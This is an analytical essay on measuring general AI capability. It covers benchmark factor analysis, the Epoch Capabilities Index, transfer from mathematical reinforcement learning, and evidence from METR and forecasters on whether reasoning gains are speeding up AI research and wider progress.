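The first component explains less of the variance in newer benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explained only about half. The second component had positive weights on tests of working independently on a computer and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because this pattern seemed to describe Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

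This second component was only borderline statistically significant. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which could make some patterns look stronger than they are. However, a later Epoch AI analysis using a different method, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports part of the result. It found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their overall level would suggest. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall level in that subject.

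### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's results on many benchmarks to one number. An average wouldn't do, because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using a formula similar to those that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams:

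expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 50% on the first, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on the second, which must therefore be about 10 points harder. A newer model, tested only on the second benchmark, scores 73%, so its capability is about 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 20 points above the older model's. The formula predicts that the newer model would score 88% on the first benchmark.

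The real calculation also estimates the slopes, and it finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method works only if enough models have scores on more than one benchmark.

Slopes matter because a benchmark that is good at separating models of similar ability can't also be good at covering a wide range of abilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

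| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other, so a large jump on a single benchmark may reflect how steeply its scores rise with capability more than a large change in capability.

The data alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

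The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, that number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues had fit the formula to these same results, so the 81% figure doesn't show how well one number would predict new scores.

The exceptions again suggest specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than expected on GeoBench and worse on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a very specialized model may score low on the index even if it excels in its own field.

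Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. These can show that a model is unusually good at one of these fields, but not which field has improved faster, because Epoch scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

### Would unrelated skills look the same?

Newer language models may be better at both mathematics and law because developers worked on both, not because gains in one carried over to the other. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older.

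Suppose that three skills have nothing to do with each other, but that developers improve all of them every year. If release dates give each benchmark's scores a standard deviation of 20 points, and independent differences between models add another 10, the correlation between any two benchmarks is:

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The correlation is the same as in the earlier example, so a single dimension would account for 87% of the variance even though improving one skill had no effect on the others.

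Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own data. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks was 0.73, but models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Correlations were nearly as high between subjects as within them. (The page gives the two medians as 0.68 and 0.79, but contradicts itself about which is which.)

One way to test the inference is to compare models after allowing for their size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Kearns estimated the score expected from a model's number of parameters and subtracted it from the actual score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

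So size explains some of the relationship but far from all of it. The remaining correlation could reflect a shared ability, or it could come from newer training methods or more training data, since models of the same size can differ greatly in both.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis of the same data, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which allows for both model size and the S-shaped relationship between capability and scores, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But a version that allowed only for the S-shape gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore seems to have resulted more from the S-shape than from model size.

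Another approach is to compare models released around the same time. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived in the last period, and Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models with broad recall. The idea is plausible, but the last row is hardly evidence for it. With only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of around 60% on average, because so few scores will correlate somewhat by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few models to confirm the change statistically.

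Even perfect controls for size and date would not explain why the scores rise together. The Claudiness analysis describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets gains everywhere. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and models improve at everything only because developers do that work to meet customer demand.

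Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even in a deep world, if it were the cheapest way to improve the underlying ability.

### Training on mathematics alone

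Training experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers can change one thing and keep the starting model the same. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

The researchers trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another to imitate the correct solutions from a set of long ones that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, wrote in its thinking mode. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks, 10 of which appear below.

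| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
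| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, although all of its training problems were mathematical. Imitation did nearly as well in mathematics and science and slightly better at planning. But the model trained by imitation got worse at programming and lost 27 points at following instructions.

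Some of the changes probably have little to do with ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guesses should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% suggests the imitation model mostly failed to answer in a form the marking program could read. That is still a fault for anyone who needs a plain answer, but it doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to recognize false statements.

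The same problem can exaggerate gains. The base model's low scores on planning and conversation may partly reflect badly formed answers. Any training that rewards a clear final answer could raise those scores without improving the model's planning or its understanding of conversations.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. Because the gains are relative, tests with low starting scores can have a large effect on the index. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the index for tasks that need little reasoning was 29.3, and nearly 90% of that came from CoQA, where the score almost tripled from a very low base.

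The index can also be high because a model barely improved at mathematics, so gains in percentage points are a better guide here. A third version, trained to imitate solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without its thinking mode, gained the least in mathematics. It averaged about 32% on the four mathematics tests, compared with 54% after reinforcement learning. Yet it had by far the highest index for transfer to other reasoning tasks, 741.5, because the index divided its large gain in planning by its very small gain in mathematics.

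### Why did imitation do more damage?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own solutions, so it mostly adjusts the probabilities of words the model was already fairly likely to use. Imitation trains the model to copy another model's text, including stylistic habits unrelated to getting the right answer. If those habits spread to other tasks, they can replace useful ones, such as keeping to the length the user asked for.

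Huan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did, on both reasoning and other tasks. On mathematics problems, it mainly promoted words that connect steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation affected many kinds of words, including ones irrelevant to the task. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a small share of tokens can account for most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

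Their measurements of the network's internal states fit less well. On mathematics, reinforcement learning shifted these states much less than imitation did (8.5 compared with 19.2 on the researchers' scale). But the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation, on the conversation, common-sense, instruction and invented-fact tests, where the two models' average scores differed most (53% and 21%). The size of the shift therefore can't explain why imitation did so much more harm.

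The team also compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Gains in reasoning again carried over to other abilities better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the models also differed in developer and training data, but it makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one training run.

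Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model's solutions could give a small model ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning did not, but Huan's experiment suggests that narrow imitation can weaken other abilities. This loss may be avoidable, because the training examples were all mathematics, and including ordinary instructions and conversations might have prevented it.

### How much carries over?

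In Huan's experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average on the four mathematics tests by 26 points and the average on the four other reasoning tests by 21. (The paper prints the second average as 60.0% after training, but its four scores average 51.0%.) Transfer was less complete than the two averages make it look, because planning alone contributed about two-thirds of the second gain. The average gain in science, programming and medicine was between 9 and 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for the imitation model.

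Transfer was weakest on tasks where step-by-step reasoning helps least. Reinforcement learning improved instruction following by only 0.8 points. HeadQA, the medical test, is probably the closest of the 12 to a test of factual recall, and scores on it rose by 2.6 points. Careful reasoning can help a model use facts it knows or rule out wrong options, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

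The contamination experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues also suggest that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. Practice on Python exercises carried over to another programming benchmark, while practice on short narratives had no clear effect on detective puzzles.

Huan's 12 benchmarks all score answers as right or wrong, and none tests essay writing, practical advice or research planning. The experiment therefore can't show whether mathematical training helps with work that has no checkable answer. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't train such work directly and could improve it only through transfer.

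The best-supported conclusion is that reinforcement learning on mathematics can help with other problems that need several exact steps, such as those in science and programming. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the controlled experiment used only one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. The training may have taught the model little about mathematics that was useful elsewhere and mainly made it work through every problem more carefully.

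To help separate these explanations, researchers could train the same base model on the same problems with random rewards, then repeat the science and programming tests. If those scores rose just as much, the training would have brought out a general habit the model already had. If they rose only with correct rewards, the gains would more likely come from learning to solve the mathematics problems.

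## Does progress in reasoning predict wider progress in AI?

AI systems have improved faster since 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Better reasoning is a plausible cause, but the dates don't show that reasoning improved first and other abilities followed. The best reason to expect reasoning to lead in future is that models that reason well can help build their successors. By November 2026, there was some evidence of this at one company, Anthropic.

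### Bottleneck, companion or early sign

People who say that reasoning matters for the future of AI can mean different things. They may mean that it is a bottleneck, so models can't do certain work, such as running a research project, until they reason better. They may mean that reasoning improves along with other abilities, as the general capability factor suggests. Or they may mean that reasoning improves before other abilities do. Only this last claim would make reasoning a leading indicator of wider progress.

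House building shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Building permits are a leading indicator, because builders need them before they start. The number of roofers at work rises along with building, so it is little help in predicting how many houses will be built next year. A shortage of roofers can be a bottleneck, but ending the shortage produces no extra houses if builders can't get land.

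It is unusually hard to tell which of a language model's abilities came first, because a company releases them all on the same day. Progress in reasoning could still come before wider progress in two ways. People take time to start using new abilities, so a gain on benchmarks might come months or years before any effect on ordinary work. Better reasoning might also speed up AI research and so improve later models.

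### The argument from 2024

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would reach human level if developers kept scaling up existing systems. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Chollet disagreed, arguing that language models match patterns and would never do such work, however large they became.

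Eggsyntax, who summarized both positions in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, thought that the disagreement turned on general reasoning. The argument has three premises:

1. If language models can't reason generally, and neither larger models nor added tools make up for it, then artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least one significant breakthrough away. Short timelines become less plausible.
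2. If nothing fundamental stops them from reasoning generally, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more plausible. Models perhaps a hundred times larger could do AI research, and progress would then probably be very fast.
3. In mid-2024, the evidence didn't settle which was true. Models did well at most everyday tasks but badly at disguised Blocksworld problems, scheduling and ARC puzzles.

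The argument's second premise removes one reason to expect slow progress, but a model could reason well and still lack something else that AI research requires. The first premise also gives no estimate of how long a breakthrough would take. OpenAI released o1-preview less than three months after the essay appeared. If reinforcement learning on long chains of thought counts as a breakthrough, Chollet could have been right about the models of early 2024, and short timelines would still have been plausible.

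### How the forecasts turned out

Eggsyntax gave probabilities for five claims and revised those probabilities in November 2024, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, after seeing o1-preview's results. The ARC claims concern the original set of puzzles and its 85% prize threshold. "Hybrid systems" pair a model with ordinary software, such as a program that tests the model's suggestions.

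| Claim | June 2024 | November 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | They did |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | Probably true: a preview of o3 scored 88% in December 2024 |
| GPT-5 or Claude 4, with Python and repeated attempts, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% | The o3 preview passed the mark before either came out |
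| GPT-6 or Claude 5 does so with the same help | 75% | 90% | True: Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% |
| The current approach, with tools, improves until it can do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Partly true so far |

The last revision implies a certain strength of evidence. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

The odds rose from 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 to 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the ratio in brackets is about 2.2. Eggsyntax must have thought o1-preview's results were roughly 2.2 times as likely if the current approach would lead to original research as if it wouldn't. This is moderate evidence, which would move somebody who started at 10% only to 19%. The numbers are also rough, since eggsyntax said the claim was hardly possible to define precisely and declined to bet either way at 65%.

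The November evidence from ARC was weaker than it looked. On the public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21% and GPT-4o scored 9%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, had also reached 21% since the first essay, so the improvement didn't require a reasoning model. The results on disguised Blocksworld were better evidence, because no earlier model had done well there.

In a later overview, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax gave an 85% chance that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they would reach AGI. Both figures assume progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power. Contributing to research is a weaker claim than doing original research, so the 85% isn't simply a further rise from 80%.

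Looking back after 18 months, eggsyntax recalled that Chollet and Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC prize together, had expected approaches based on language models to stall far below 85%, a prediction that failed. Eggsyntax says that when skeptics name a missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it, and accuses the best-known skeptics, including Marcus, of hardly changing their minds.

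The pattern is a good reason to distrust claims that models will never do some particular thing, but it is weaker support for forecasts of wider progress. Four of the five claims in the table concern ARC, so they aren't independent tests.

### Did faster progress begin before reasoning models?

If reasoning caused the recent acceleration, the acceleration shouldn't have started before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the best score on its Capabilities Index, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines fitted the data better than one, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year until April 8, 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterward. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before the reasoning model o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024.

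Taken at face value, this means the acceleration came first. But the method requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump and tends to date one too early.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the best scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models, which rose by 6 and 14 points a year respectively. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points higher (137.3 compared with 132.6). Extended backward, it meets the other line in early February 2024. So even if progress had not sped up until September, a method that doesn't allow for jumps could easily have dated the speed-up several months earlier.

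The same data also contain evidence that progress sped up even without reasoning models. The best non-reasoning model scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 137.6 in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). The top score barely changed in the first year, then rose 11 points in the second. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the flat first year may be partly due to measurement error. Still, the most natural reading is that progress in non-reasoning models sped up during 2024 and that reasoning models then added a jump.

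Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models showing both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and developers were also using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at around the same time, so the data can't separate these causes.

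The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without any outside tools, and its scores rose at a steady pace. Developers may not have trained models for such tasks. The researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change in pace.

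None of this tests whether reasoning leads. The index includes many reasoning problems, so a gain in reasoning raises the index on the same day. A proper test would need a measure of wider progress that leaves out mathematics and code. A forecaster could then fit an equation such as:

wider gain this quarter = a + b × (wider gain last quarter) + c × (reasoning gain last quarter)

If *c* were reliably above zero, recent gains in reasoning would help predict gains in other areas better than past gains in those areas do alone. Reasoning models have existed for only about nine quarters, which is too few to estimate three numbers with any confidence.

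Whether progress has sped up also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* gives the example of a person whose chance of beating a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The second gain is smaller than the first in percentage points, but the two are equal on the scale used for chess ratings. Nobody knows which scale, if any, measures capability itself, so faster growth in Epoch's index doesn't necessarily mean that anything else has sped up.

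### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more practical measure called the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software.

In January 2026, METR updated the measure, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, horizons become about 7 times longer in a year, and at the second about 17 times. Growth was therefore slower in 2023 than later, but because both periods simply start with a calendar year, the two rates don't show when or why it sped up. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in METR's data and found one in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. That fits the idea that reasoning training helps most with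 long tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the rate at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing costs. Suppose a company uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training, and multiplies that amount by ten every year. After two years it uses equal amounts for both. From then on, reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold each year unless the whole computing budget grows nearly as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued that the returns from scaling up language models are diminishing.

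METR can no longer measure the longest time horizons reliably, so its data can't settle whether progress in reasoning predicts wider progress in AI. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives the longest horizon as roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes the 80% figure as about the same as that of older models. If success falls with the logarithm of task length along the kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, these two figures imply a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is far outside the data and shouldn't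 be taken literally, but it shows why a model with a long horizon at 50% can still need constant supervision.

The reply to this objection is Eggsyntax's argument that if models can do something unreliably now, they will probably do it reliably later. That has happened with many tasks, but the two horizons can grow at different rates, so the 80% figure is a better guide for forecasting unsupervised work.

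Small changes in assumptions greatly affect extrapolations of this trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) revised the forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

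| Doubling time | 80% horizon needed | Date reached, starting from 27 minutes in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | Early 2032 |
| 4 months | 3 working years | Mid-2030 |
| 4 months | 1 working year | Late 2029 |

The dates assume a working year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median is earlier than these dates, presumably because newer models had longer horizons and he thinks the doubling time may shrink.

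By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were looking for alternatives to time horizons, because it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They favor coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and they estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, for example, the extra speed is 0.5. After one doubling they would work twice as fast, and after another, three times as fast. The update's other new measure is revenue, and neither measure is a test of reasoning.

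### Is AI speeding up AI research?

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic that drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

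Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward, according to Globaia. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. People still led the work, with AI mostly assisting.

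Anthropic's acceleration is the best evidence so far that better models can bring about wider progress. It began about a year after the first reasoning models, which is consistent with reasoning having contributed. But the evidence comes from one company, and reasoning is only one of the things that improved in that year. A model might also help researchers more because it knows more, uses tools better or costs less to run.

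METR noted two other reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would help others to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

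Other measures of research speed are less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had earlier criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR (2026) also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

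Anthropic also reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding took a share *s* of researchers' time and became *k* times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Making coding eight times faster (*k* = 8) speeds up researchers' work overall by a factor of 1.8 if coding took half of their time and 3.3 if it took four-fifths. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

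Speed can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of the researcher's usual work, AI made the task ten times as fast but only doubled the value of that hour.

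### A step or a loop?

Forecasters disagree about whether the acceleration at Anthropic will continue. It could be a "loop", in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models, or a "step", in which the pace rises once and then stays at the new level. Globaia cites an analysis in the publication *Scheme* that found both fit the data equally well.

| Explanation | Progress in 2027, in years at the old pace |
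|---|---|
| A step, with the pace staying at about 2 times | About 2 |
| A loop, in the AI Futures Project's model | 4 to 5 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that progress is 2 times as fast, with AI responsible for 80% of the speedup. It concludes that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8 = 1.74. All six forecasters in the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

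That is a large revision after one report, and it depends heavily on the loop. *Scheme* projected that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speedup was 1.2 to 1.5 times. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single step, at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models METR saw were not. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the same blogger puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

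### Effects outside AI companies

Revenue seems to fit the idea that economic effects follow benchmark gains after a delay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

But combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. As Todd explains, OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Continued acceleration depends mainly on whether Anthropic can keep growing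 10-fold a year now that it is large.

Evidence from computer security is more direct. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The rise came within about two months of Anthropic's announcement in April that the model could find vulnerabilities without human help. The organizations may also have searched harder because of the announcement, so the model may not account for all of the rise.

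Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that OpenAI found better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions earlier models could already answer. The main gains in 2025 were in coding agents, which few people use. Even among programmers, the benefits were slow to appear. METR found in one 2025 study that an AI coding assistant reduced productivity by 19%. Satisfaction among ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of progress in reasoning, and benchmark gains don't reliably predict how soon a particular workplace will benefit.

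### What reasoning may not be enough for

One objection to treating reasoning as the key to wider progress is that jobs also require people to learn as they work. In November 2024, a reader of eggsyntax's second essay guessed that AI would reach human-level reasoning on most problems in about two years, but might still be unable to learn an arbitrary job and then do it competently. That distinction now looks perceptive. GPT-6 Astra could learn an unfamiliar game when it kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that memory features can provide some of this ability to learn. But a game is far shorter than a job, and its rules don't change.

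Another reader objected that much of what people know about the world is never written down, and that models learn mostly from written text. Eggsyntax replied that the same kind of training had extended to images and video, and asked for specific tasks that models would be unable to do. That is a fair request, because vague claims about tacit knowledge are hard to test. One such task may be making the most important contributions to model training, which METR found AI couldn't yet do by itself. Experienced researchers know things about which experiments are worth running that they may never have written down, but METR's finding doesn't establish that this is why AI falls short.

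Cost could also limit the effects of better reasoning, because long chains of thought take a lot of computation. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" to work out when AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 performs similarly to its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps on average. Eggsyntax writes that companies will pay for a lot of computation when the work is valuable enough, as AI research is. If so, cost will delay ordinary uses more than it delays AI research.

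The most serious objection is that developers train for what benchmarks measure. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mainly in subjects with checkable answers, and Anthropic may also tune its models to the tests in its own index. If gains in mathematics and code come from training on mathematics and code, they may not predict gains in anything else. The rise in vulnerability disclosures suggests that some of the gains are useful outside tests, but finding a flaw in software is also a task with easily checked answers.

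### What a forecaster should watch

No single measure of reasoning is a dependable leading indicator, but some are more useful than others.

| Measure | What it could show early | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First scores on a new kind of puzzle | Whether models can handle unfamiliar problems | The harness can change the score greatly, and developers can practice once the format is public |
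| 80% time horizon | How much work people can hand over | It covers mostly software, and METR has few very long tasks |
| Scores on tasks that developers haven't trained for | Whether gains are spreading beyond mathematics and code | There are few such tests, and they stop qualifying once developers notice them |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | What public models will do months later | Outsiders rarely see them, and companies choose the tests |
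| AI's contribution to AI research | Whether a loop has started | Staff overestimate it, and companies redact the evidence |

If gains in reasoning come before gains in other abilities, progress on tests such as WeirdML V2 should speed up some time after progress in mathematics and code does. As of April 2026, about a year and a half after the release of o1-preview, progress on these tests had not sped up.

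A forecaster can learn more from any of these measures by predicting what should follow a gain and by when. After GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, for example, someone who thinks that progress on puzzles comes before wider progress could predict that the 80% time horizon, or the pace of improvement on WeirdML V2, will rise above its earlier trend by September 2027. If neither does, the success on ARC-AGI-3 was probably specific to games of that kind.
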